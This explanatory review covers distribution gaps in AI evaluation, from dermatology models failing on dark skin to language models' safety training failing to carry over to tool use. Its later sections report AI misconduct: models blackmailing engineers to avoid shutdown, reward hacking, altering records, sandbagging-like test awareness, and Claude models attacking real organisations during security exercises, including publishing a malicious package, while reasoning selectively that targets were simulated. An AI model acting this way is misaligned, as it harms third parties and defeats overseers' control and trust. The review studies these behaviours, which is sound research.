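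The 2021 reply adds that the data defect correlation accounts only for biased sampling, not for other errors such as badly worded questions, and that a biased survey may still track trends. The evidence on this is mixed. Both large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Delphi-Facebook's ranking of the states hardly matched the official one in March (rank correlation 0.31) but matched it fairly well by May (0.78), although its error on the national figure had grown.

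Surveys in other countries also had large errors. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, an Indian survey with a median of 25,000 answers was wrong by an average of 37 percentage points, and one with 2,700 was wrong by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys and found a median error of 9.8 points. Most overestimated vaccination, but seven of the eight earliest underestimated it, so a correction calculated in spring could have increased the error by autumn. Small surveys can also be wrong. Bradley and colleagues examined three other small or medium-sized American surveys, and two missed the official figure.

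### Subtypes that nobody had labelled

Even when a medical dataset includes every kind of patient, labels that are too coarse can hide a model's failures. A label such as "fracture" covers several subtypes, and a good average can conceal poor results on one of them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this *hidden stratification* in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

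A model that detected hip fractures in X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital found 98.1% of 643 fractures. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by type, which showed that the model had found only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 "cervical" ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Subtle fractures, the ones for which a doctor would most want help, were 6% of the total but about a third of the dozen or so that the model missed.

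The same study measured this problem in the collapsed-lung model that relied on chest tubes. It used the *AUC*, the probability that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.94 for patients who already had a tube and 0.77 for those who did not. In the test set, 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a tube.

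These tests included the neglected patients, but only as a minority. A test at another hospital would have revealed the failures only if someone had labelled the subtypes there too, because its average score would also come mostly from easy cases. Developers usually break scores down by whatever the hospital recorded, such as age and sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this cannot detect failures caused by something the records omit, such as a difference in how a machine produced the image.

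### Skin cancer on dark skin

Dermatologists often describe skin by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). The scale was designed to classify how skin reacts to sunlight, not to measure colour in general, but most studies use it. Before 2022, tests of skin-cancer software included very little dark skin. *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology* (2021) mentions a validation set in which fewer than 3% of cases had type V skin and exactly one had type VI.

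For *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) collected 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics, each with a biopsy result. The collection, called Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), has 208 images of light skin (types I and II), 241 of intermediate skin and 207 of dark skin (types V and VI). The researchers matched the light and dark groups by diagnosis, age, sex and date, so that a difference in scores would not simply reflect different diseases. They tested how well three existing models told cancers from harmless lesions. The table gives each model's AUC.

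| Model | Its original test | All DDI images | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

At its usual threshold, ModelDerm detected 41% of the cancers on light skin and 12% of those on dark skin, or about 6 out of 48. DeepDerm detected 69% on light skin and 23% on dark skin.

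Skin tone explains only part of the decline. Every model scored at least 0.2 lower on light skin than on its original test. DDI includes uncommon diseases, and leaving them out raised all three overall scores. Its images are also ordinary close-up photographs, whereas HAM 10000 had trained only on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument held against the skin.

*Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, retrained DeepDerm with group DRO, a method designed to improve performance on the groups a model handles worst. The AUC barely changed, at 0.62 on light skin and 0.50 on dark skin. The training images had no record of skin tone, so the researchers had to use the source of each image as a stand-in. Further training on DDI images raised DeepDerm's AUC to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and HAM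 10000 scored 0.74 and 0.77 after the same training. Because the DDI training and test images came from the same clinics, these results show that the models could learn the task on dark skin, but not how well they would do elsewhere.

Dark skin was rare or absent in both the training data and the original tests, so those tests could show little about how well the models worked on it. Testing on another public dataset would not have revealed the problem, because none had biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin. Labels from doctors who had seen only the photographs might also have hidden part of it, because a panel of three dermatologists caught 72% of the cancers on light skin but 59% on dark skin. These figures are imprecise, since each group had fewer than 50 cancers.

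An external test that includes dark skin can still mislead if it reports only an average. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) describes models that were trained on the HAM10000 images and then tested on 165 images from Bogotá. Overall accuracy was about 72%, about the same as on the original test. But *precision*, the share of cancer warnings that were correct, was lowest for darker skin.

*Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022) reports how classifiers performed on skin tones missing only from their training data. Models trained on only the lightest skin identified one group of inflammatory diseases in 31.1% of cases on intermediate skin and 24.3% on dark skin. For psoriasis, they did better on dark skin, identifying 75.3% of cases compared with 49.5% on intermediate skin. The effect of a missing group can therefore vary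 by disease, and a developer could not have predicted it from the skin tones alone.

### Newer models

Recent studies suggest that unfamiliar diseases now cause more errors than unfamiliar skin tones, although few include enough patients with dark skin to be sure. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google model on cases from 22 clinics around San Francisco. The right diagnosis was among the model's first three in 82.6% of held-out cases from its original sources, but in 73.6% of cases photographed by the clinics' staff and 70.7% of cases photographed by patients.

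Age, sex and skin type had no detectable association with the errors, but the kind of disease did. Infections, for example, were more common at the new clinics than in the training data. When Rikhye and colleagues resampled the new cases to match the original mix of diseases, most of the loss disappeared. They also tried adding cases from the new clinics to the training data:

| Version of the model | Staff photographs | Patient photographs |
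|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Retrained with randomly chosen new cases | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| Retrained with new cases chosen to favour rarer diseases | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| Final layer retrained on such cases, scores recalibrated | 85.9% | 84.2% |
| Stanford dermatologists | 77.8% | 86.8% |

These diseases were scarce in training but present in the external test, so the test could reveal the problem and guide the repair. The test provides much less evidence about skin tone, because only 63 patients were known to have type V or VI skin. Accuracy for them has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a gap of 10 points.

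Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, reach the same conclusion with public data. They fitted a simple classifier to the internal features of a network trained on skin cancers. Its balanced accuracy was 0.62 on familiar cancers and 0.21 on a collection of mostly rashes and infections, where guessing would score 0.14. On DDI, the gap between the best-served and worst-served skin tones ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 across the four models they tried. The cancer network did worst on the lightest skin, and another model did worst on the darkest.

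The comparison is less decisive than the paper's title implies. The drop of 0.41 comes from tasks with seven or eight possible answers and the tone gap comes from a yes-or-no task, so the numbers are on different scales. Each skin-tone group also had only 55 to 77 test images, so chance alone could produce a gap of roughly 0.1 between the best and worst of three groups. A model trained on a wide range of skin diseases did clearly better, scoring 0.36 on the rashes and infections, and 0.41 with just ten labelled examples of each category.

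Other work still finds that models do worse on dark skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pools earlier studies and finds a gap of 0.07 in AUC, compared with 0.09 to 0.15 for the three models that Daneshjou and colleagues tested on DDI. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a test of ChatGPT-4o on 324 biopsy-confirmed images, in which the model was significantly less accurate at recognising melanoma on darker skin. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) presents a model designed to serve all skin tones. Its accuracy on the worst-served group in DDI was five times that of standard models, but its worst-group score on another benchmark was only 41.4%.

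General-purpose models have come close to individual dermatologists on average. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) compared three low- and mid-priced models with dermatologists on 78 cases. Gemini 3 Flash's first diagnosis matched the consensus of two dermatologists 29.1% of the time, and a third dermatologist's matched it 28.6% of the time. When a match between any of the suggested diagnoses counted, Gemini scored 68.4% and the third dermatologist 74.4%. About 18 of the 78 people reported type V or VI skin, too few for a useful comparison by skin tone.

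### Outcomes that nobody recorded

DDI mostly lacks spots that looked harmless, because every image shows a lesion that a doctor chose to biopsy. This is an example of *selective labels*, which *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) defines as a bias that arises when past decisions hide the true outcome in some cases. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would miss trial only if it releases them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from laboratory testing, child welfare, hiring, lending and policing.

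Suppose 1,000 of the clinic's patients have identical records. Their doctor notices that 200 of them look ill but does not record this. The doctor orders a definitive test for all 200 and for one in ten of the others.

| | Look ill | Do not look ill | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Patients who have the disease | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Patients who get the test | 200 | 80 | 280 |
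| Cases the test finds | 100 | 4 | 104 |

The true risk for someone with this record is 14%. A model trained on the tested patients will estimate it at 37% (104 out of 280). If the clinic instead counts everyone without a test as healthy, the model will estimate it at 10.4%. Checking the model on held-out tested patients would not reveal the first error, because 37% of them have the disease too.

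If the doctor had recorded who looked ill, the clinic could give each of the 80 tested patients who looked well a weight of 10. That yields $100 + 4\times10 = 140$ cases, the right answer, with a standard error of about 20 cases. But if the doctor had tested nobody who looked well, the clinic would have no results from that group to weight. The worst-case bounds for a missing group would then put the risk between 10% and 90%. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. This can happen when decision-makers follow their information so consistently that some kinds of people are never tested.

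In the example, people who look well are rare among the labelled cases. If the doctor were stricter about whom to test, they would be absent from both the training and test data, even though the archive holds their records. A second hospital that chose patients for testing in the same way would reproduce the error, and a model could easily pass an evaluation there. The clinic would need results from a place that tests everyone, or tests some patients chosen at random.

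Researchers can measure how much missing outcomes harm a model in simulations, where they know every outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulates a child-protection hotline where outcomes are known only for cases that staff chose to investigate. Every method trained on those outcomes did worse than when it was trained on complete ones. With real patients, there may be no complete outcomes to compare against. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery can be observed. For the remaining patients, it scores models against experts' estimates of what would have happened. This includes those patients in the test, but if the experts share a mistake, a prediction that repeats it will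 be scored as correct.

### Whether fairness carries over to other hospitals

Even when every group is present and labelled, a test at one hospital may not show how a model will treat those groups at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a hospital in Boston. Each model had to detect one of three conditions or recognise an X-ray with no abnormal finding. They then tested the models on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

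One study measured unfairness as the difference between groups in how often a model missed illness. With ordinary training, the gap between age groups was as large as 30 percentage points. Several methods reduced the gaps at the hospital that supplied the training data, with little loss of overall performance. Some gave more weight to neglected groups, and others removed information about age, sex or race from the network's internal features.

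The models that performed best overall in Boston also tended to perform best elsewhere, but fairness was less predictable. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and a patient trait. In five, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relation was positive but weak. The correlation ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lungs and age, to −0.50, for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race. Fairness in Boston was a reasonable guide to fairness elsewhere in half of the combinations, but a developer could not have known in advance which half.

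A gap can open because the move harms one group more than another. If $L_g$ is the error rate for group $g$ and $\Delta L_g$ is how much it changes between hospitals, then

$$L_1^{\text{new}} - L_2^{\text{new}} = \big(L_1^{\text{old}} - L_2^{\text{old}}\big) + \big(\Delta L_1 - \Delta L_2\big).$$

A model that is fair where it was trained can still be unfair elsewhere, because its error rate may rise more for one group than for another. In one example, a model trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly declared sick men and sick women healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 higher for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

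Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and trait, gaps in error rates between groups were smaller on average when Yang and colleagues chose the model whose internal features revealed least about patients' demographic traits than when they chose the model with the smallest gap on the original data. Removing demographic information has a drawback where a trait affects the disease directly, as sex does in breast cancer. Equalising the error rates also tended to make the models' predicted probabilities less reliable for some groups than for others.

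The groups in this study were present in both the training data and the home test, so the failure came from the change of hospital. An external test with scores for each group could reveal it, but US regulators did not require external tests of such models when the paper appeared. Many hospitals could not compare scores by group anyway. Of the six X-ray collections, only those from Boston and Stanford record patients' race, so the researchers could check whether a model trained in Boston performed equally well for Black and white patients at only one other site, Stanford.

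## Situations missing from language-model training and tests

Most companies that sell large language models keep the training text secret, and even their own staff could read only a tiny fraction of it. It is therefore hard to say what counts as out-of-distribution for these models.

Almost any prompt of a few hundred words is new as an exact sequence, so by that standard nearly everything users type is out-of-distribution. If we instead count as familiar anything that somebody could have written online, almost nothing is. Another option is to measure how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the *perplexity* is

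$$\exp\!\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right),$$

which is 1 if the model predicts every token with certainty and 50 if it gives each one a probability of 1 in 50. A commenter on *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers this measure but finds it circular, because it defines unfamiliar text as whatever the model is unfamiliar with.

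Perplexity can also miss a new situation made up of ordinary text. A note saying that a computer has no internet access is unremarkable, and so is a genuine security certificate from a website, but it is odd for a model to come across both during one task. The topic of a prompt can be familiar when the situation is not, for instance because the task is very long, involves a real computer system, or is in a language that few people write online.

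### Languages with little training text

Gaps in language coverage are the easiest to measure because researchers can estimate how much text exists in each language. For *M-GATE* (2026), Burkert and two colleagues at RWS, a language-services company, tested 53 models on 30 languages. They used each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a rough guide to its share of the training text. English makes up 41% of Common Crawl and Fijian about 0.0001%.

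Each model translated the same English sentences into another language and back. Three AI judges then compared the result with the original and scored how much of the meaning remained, from 0 to 1. The table gives the average score over all models on the harder half of the sentences.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 2.53% | 0.89 |
| German | 5.98% | 0.88 |
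| French | 4.61% | 0.87 |
| Maltese | Among the lowest of the 30 | 0.74 |
| Fijian | 0.0001% | 0.29 |

Guarani scored 0.31 and Quechua 0.30. Across the 29 languages other than English, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl was 0.86. Burkert and colleagues point out that Maltese, the main exception, is an official language of the European Union, so models may have learned it from carefully translated documents that make up little of the web.

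Low scores come only partly from missing data, since some languages are harder to translate to and from English than others. The gap between the weakest and best-supported languages is also narrowing. Between the oldest and newest models, released from 2024 to 2026, the average score for the ten languages with the weakest online presence rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. The average for the best-supported languages, excluding English, rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because it had less room to improve.

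Other tests show similar gaps. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that leading open models score above 88 in well-supported languages and below 50 in others, a level it describes as unusable. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), the best models were right more than 98% of the time in the languages with the most text. In the languages with the least text, all the models scored between 60% and 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

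Tests that translate English questions are less reliable. On one such test, GPT-5 appeared to lose 17.6% of its accuracy in French, a language with plenty of training text. Translation errors and scoring details can distort these gaps, according to *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025).

Training data includes a little Fijian, so the problem is mostly one of skewed proportions. But a particular combination, such as advice on drug doses in Fijian, may well be missing altogether. The model would then have to combine medicine learned in other languages with the little Fijian it knows, and a medical test in English would not show whether it can.

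### Safety training in chats, behaviour with tools

Developers increasingly use language models as *agents*, which carry out tasks by operating software tools, but until recently most safety training took place in chats. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks and had begun to misbehave more generally. After safety training on chat-like prompts, the model behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks.

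Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced the same pattern on a smaller scale in *Conditional misalignment*. Earlier work had found that training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful or dishonest answers on unrelated subjects. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chats. On ordinary questions, such as how to make money quickly, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the prompt also told the model to write its answer inside a template from a Python program, the rate was 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, the rate was below 2.1% without the template and 31.2% with it.

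Training the models on up to 10,000 harmless chats after the insecure code did not solve the problem either. The chats had taught the models how to behave in chats, so they could pass the standard tests, which were also chats, but they could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the code.

Anthropic's 2025 study also tried *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model in the training prompts that the bad behaviour is acceptable there, to keep it from learning to behave badly in general. Dubiński and colleagues found that this prevented misbehaviour on ordinary questions, but prompts worded like that statement could still trigger it, even when they meant the opposite. This triggering effect was weaker when the training examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning.

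### What closed the gap

The best evidence on remedies comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can reach its goal or avoid being shut down by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude 4 models sometimes did so. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of chats without tools, and the researchers concluded that this was largely why the models misbehaved.

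They gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios.

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI does nothing wrong | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
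| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Chats in which the AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The chats in the last row worked as well as 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. This is surprising because in those chats the user has the dilemma, and the AI has no tools and takes no action. The model trained on them also did better on a broader set of safety tests. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, misbehaviour was 19%.

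Closing a coverage gap therefore does not always require examples from the missing situation. In another experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's principles reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety chats also helped a little, even though the model never needed the tools.

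Training on scenarios close to the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour on that test but not on other safety tests, so the developers lost a warning sign and gained little safety. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from them it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

Success on the blackmail scenarios doesn't show how a model will behave with other tools and temptations. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes agents in other simulated jobs that altered records or hid a change to a program. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared models with and without tools, under identical prompts and rules, and found that some followed the rules when they could only write text but broke them when they could use tools.

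### Real systems described as a simulation

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player attacks a practice target to find hidden information. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a mistake in a partner company's set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents in July, and the company later found a fourth.

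| Model | What it did | How it described its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in the public store of Python software, which 15 outside systems installed | A simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | A sealed replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied and altered user records at a company with almost the same name as the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |
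| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of a third party's machine after failing to abort the task | Part of the exercise |

At first Anthropic treated these incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation in a fuller study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It now blames the models' recklessness and *biased reasoning*, by which it means reading evidence selectively to justify carrying on.

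The situation was probably missing from training and testing. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted systems. Many of its training tasks are simulations, so a model that concluded it was in a simulation during training was usually right. Anthropic suggests that this may bias models towards the same conclusion when they are uncertain.

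But Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of computer output from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by written reasoning that clearly identified such evidence as real. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31%, counting only the period when it was examining whether the internet was real.

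The contrast is a little unfair, because the copies were asked a direct question and the original model was not. A better comparison comes from pausing the incident at different points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, about 88% of its answers were yes. By the 250th of its nearly 1,900 actions, the share had fallen to about 15%. The model's earlier work seems to have changed how it interpreted the evidence.

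The researchers edited the record at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, making the internet look more real. The share of replies saying the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went ahead stayed at about 45%. Telling the model explicitly that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, though in 22% of trials it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Reminding the model which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the latest message, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

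Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It identified the company as real, so stronger evidence of that made no difference. A banner saying access was not permitted reduced the rate at which it kept interacting with the company's site from 69% to 23%, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

I think the two explanations overlap. Judging one piece of output in answer to a question is a short, familiar task, and that ability did not carry over reliably to judging output hundreds of actions into an impossible exercise, after a prompt had said that nothing was real. Training on similar situations seems to help. Anthropic had some tasks that were impossible to complete honestly and rewarded a model for giving up, but left them out of the final training of Mythos 5. In a later experiment, a version trained on more tasks of this kind had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared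 with 4 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

The missing situation does not fully explain the behaviour. Anthropic found no single cause, and a model that acknowledges its target may be real should not need special training to stop. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after UK government testers had deliberately given it access. This kind of behaviour can therefore occur without a hidden connection.

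Testing a repair is difficult because nobody can safely let a model attack real organisations. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. The result is encouraging, but simulated tests can't measure how often the models would mistake a real system for a simulated one.

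### How broad should alignment training be?

*Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that training should cover more of the situations a model could encounter. Its author once helped train a network to recognise forks. A new fork of a familiar design is a mild test, but a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is much harder. In the author's view, hoping that a model trained as a chatbot will behave well with great power is like expecting the network to recognise the second fork without training on anything like it.

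The essay proposes training models on more kinds of decision and varying the circumstances of each. In one example, a user argues persuasively that the model should help copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. Including even a small proportion of such examples would take modest resources and give the model some direct training on the decisions that matter most.

The commenter who called perplexity circular also objects that nobody knows which dimensions to broaden. Prompts can vary in so many ways that even slightly broader coverage might take vastly more data. Suppose a situation has 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the model has tools, whether the task is possible and whether anyone is watching. These features have $2^{20}$ combinations, just over a million, so 10,000 examples would cover less than 1% of them.

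According to the essay, nobody has a good map of these dimensions, but models have probably learned abstract ones such as honesty. If each of the 20 features affected behaviour separately, a model would need to learn only 21 quantities, one for each feature and one for the starting point. But the features could interact, as drugs X and Y might. For example, a model could be honest in general but dishonest when nobody can check, and the essay warns that training might reward only the kind of honesty that a grader can see.

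Experiments suggest that training carries over widely. Training on the advice chats changed how a model acted with tools, and large models have outperformed the weaker models that labelled their training data. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up safety methods with only 55 tasks involving computer files, then tested them on eight other kinds of tool, including databases and shopping sites. Attacks on the unprotected agents succeeded 41% to 63% of the time. One method reduced this to between 16% and 34%, and the paper's own method reduced it further in nearly every case.

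Bad behaviour also carries over to new situations, as the experiments with insecure code show. In a simulation of another cyberattack, none of Anthropic's released models attacked an outside company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained on tasks that rewarded cheating attacked one in 38% of runs. Wide transfer therefore does not guarantee safety. It also has limits in research, where two leading models recovered little of the benefit of a training method they had not seen.

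Developers cannot list every situation, as the critics say, but the advice chats show that they don't have to. They do need a way to tell whether the training has carried over, which another commenter calls the hardest part. According to that commenter, Anthropic had already tried something like the essay's proposal with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model became better at detecting when it was being tested. An unusual moral dilemma may look staged to a model, which could then behave well only because it has detected a test.

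Once developers train a model on a scenario, they can no longer use that scenario as an independent test. Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. Anthropic kept such scenarios out of training for later models, so that a good score would still be evidence of behaviour the models had not practised.

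## How missing groups and situations can be found or allowed for

What the clinic can learn about group C, the 10% of its patients missing from its archive, depends mostly on what other information it can get. It has at least its test set. It may also have unlabelled records of current patients, and it may be able to consult people who know about group C or pay for new diagnoses.

### Searching the test set for groups that fail

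A developer with a labelled test set but no list of groups can search the set automatically for kinds of example that the model handles badly. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a "blindspot" in a set $D$ of labelled images as a subset $\Psi \subset D$ that a person could describe in words and on which the model does much worse than on the rest. The task is to find every blindspot in $D$. This can reveal groups that nobody had listed, but it cannot reveal group C, because $D$ contains none of its patients.

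Their method, PlaneSpot, takes all the test images with the same correct label and works in five steps:

1. Record the network's internal representation of each image, just before the output layer.
2. Flatten the representations onto a plane, so that each image has two coordinates between 0 and 1.
3. Add the network's confidence in the correct label, multiplied by a chosen weight, as a third coordinate.
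4. Fit a mixture of bell curves to the points, which sorts them into clusters of similar images with similar confidence.
5. Rank the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

To measure how well such methods work, Plumb and colleagues created models with known failures by giving certain kinds of training image the wrong label. They counted a failure as found if the clusters lying mostly inside it together covered most of it. "Most" meant 80% for computer-generated shapes and 50% for photographs.

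| Method | Planted failures found, generated shapes | Planted failures found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

The methods generally found a smaller share of a model's failures when it had several or when the failing group was narrower. Natural failures may be even harder to find, because the models trained on generated shapes got nearly every image in a planted group wrong, whereas a real model might get 70% of a neglected group right.

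*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method. It requires a model that first predicts concepts with human names, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then predicts the label from those. The method clusters the model's mistakes by their concept predictions. For each known failing group, the researchers checked the ten most typical images in the best-matching cluster. Between 78% and 100% of these belonged to the group, depending on the dataset and how the model was trained, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino. Ten images are weak evidence of how much of a group the cluster contains. The method can also show whether the model predicted a concept wrongly or predicted every concept correctly but failed on a rare combination. In the second case, more examples of that combination should help. The method needs a complete list of concepts, and developers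 who have overlooked a group may have no concept for it.

Somebody still has to work out what the examples in a cluster have in common. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) automated this step by fitting a simple classifier to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones, then picking the caption that best matched the side with the wrong answers. The researchers tested the method on 20 broad classes of picture, such as aquatic mammals. Each class had five subclasses, one of which they had made rare in the training data. The method picked the rare subclass's caption in 80% of the classes. However, it had only five captions to choose from, and the researchers had made sure that the right one was among them.

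People do less well without such a list. For *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed sets of images to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe the group on which the model was failing. The researchers then collected other images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the whole class. Of the descriptions based on Domino's clusters, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot's clusters and 35% for a random selection of errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random selection was statistically significant.

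Clusters that the students found easy to describe were no more likely to be described correctly. Plumb and colleagues explain how a description can go wrong. If a model recognises 90% of zebras standing near people, a search for errors may return only the other 10%, and a developer who looks at them will conclude that the model always fails on zebras near people. Any group found this way therefore needs a fresh test. All three students who saw a cluster described the same group in only a quarter of cases. The X-rays chosen by OODSelect were similarly hard to characterise.

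### Listing the combinations that a dataset lacks

A *coverage audit* can find gaps in the data if the developer knows which values each attribute can take. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) gives efficient ways to find combinations of attribute values with too few examples, and to work out the least extra data needed to fill the gaps.

Suppose the clinic's form records group (A, B or C), sex, one of five age bands, whether the patient takes drug X, and whether the patient takes drug Y. That makes $3 \times 2 \times 5 \times 2 \times 2 = 120$ combinations. All 40 combinations with group C are empty, but the audit can report them as a single gap, "group C". If nobody in the archive takes both drugs, that is a second gap. Records of group C patients who take both drugs would help to fill the two gaps at once.

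An audit can find a value that is on the form but in none of the records. If the form offers only groups A and B, or doesn't ask about group at all, the audit won't show that other groups are missing. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) recommends checking whether data represent the populations and scenarios a model must handle, but says that quantitative measures of this are still limited.

### Comparing the archive with current patients

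Unlabelled records from actual use can reveal a group that nobody had listed. If a share $\delta$ of current patients belongs to a group, the probability that $n$ randomly chosen records include at least one from that group is $1-(1-\delta)^n$. A 99% chance requires 44 records for group C and about 4,600 for a group that makes up one patient in 1,000. If the records include each patient's group, the clinic will notice group C within days and can estimate its size.

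If they don't, the clinic can compare the model's internal representations of old and new patients. In *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction*, O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues (2022) divide the representations of labelled test images into regions with different error rates, then draw a box around the test images in each region. A new, unlabelled image that falls inside a box gets that region's error rate, and one that falls outside every box gets the outcome "unknown".

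Suppose 70% of the clinic's new patients fall into regions where the model was right 96% of the time, 20% into regions where it was right 85% of the time, and 10% outside every box. The first two groups contribute $0.7 \times 96\% + 0.2 \times 85\% = 84.2\%$, and the third can add between 0 and 10 percentage points, so the model's accuracy on new patients is between 84.2% and 94.2%. O'Brien and colleagues tested the method on pictures of pedestrians, skin lesions and animals, and report that it gave the best predictions in 13 of 15 comparisons.

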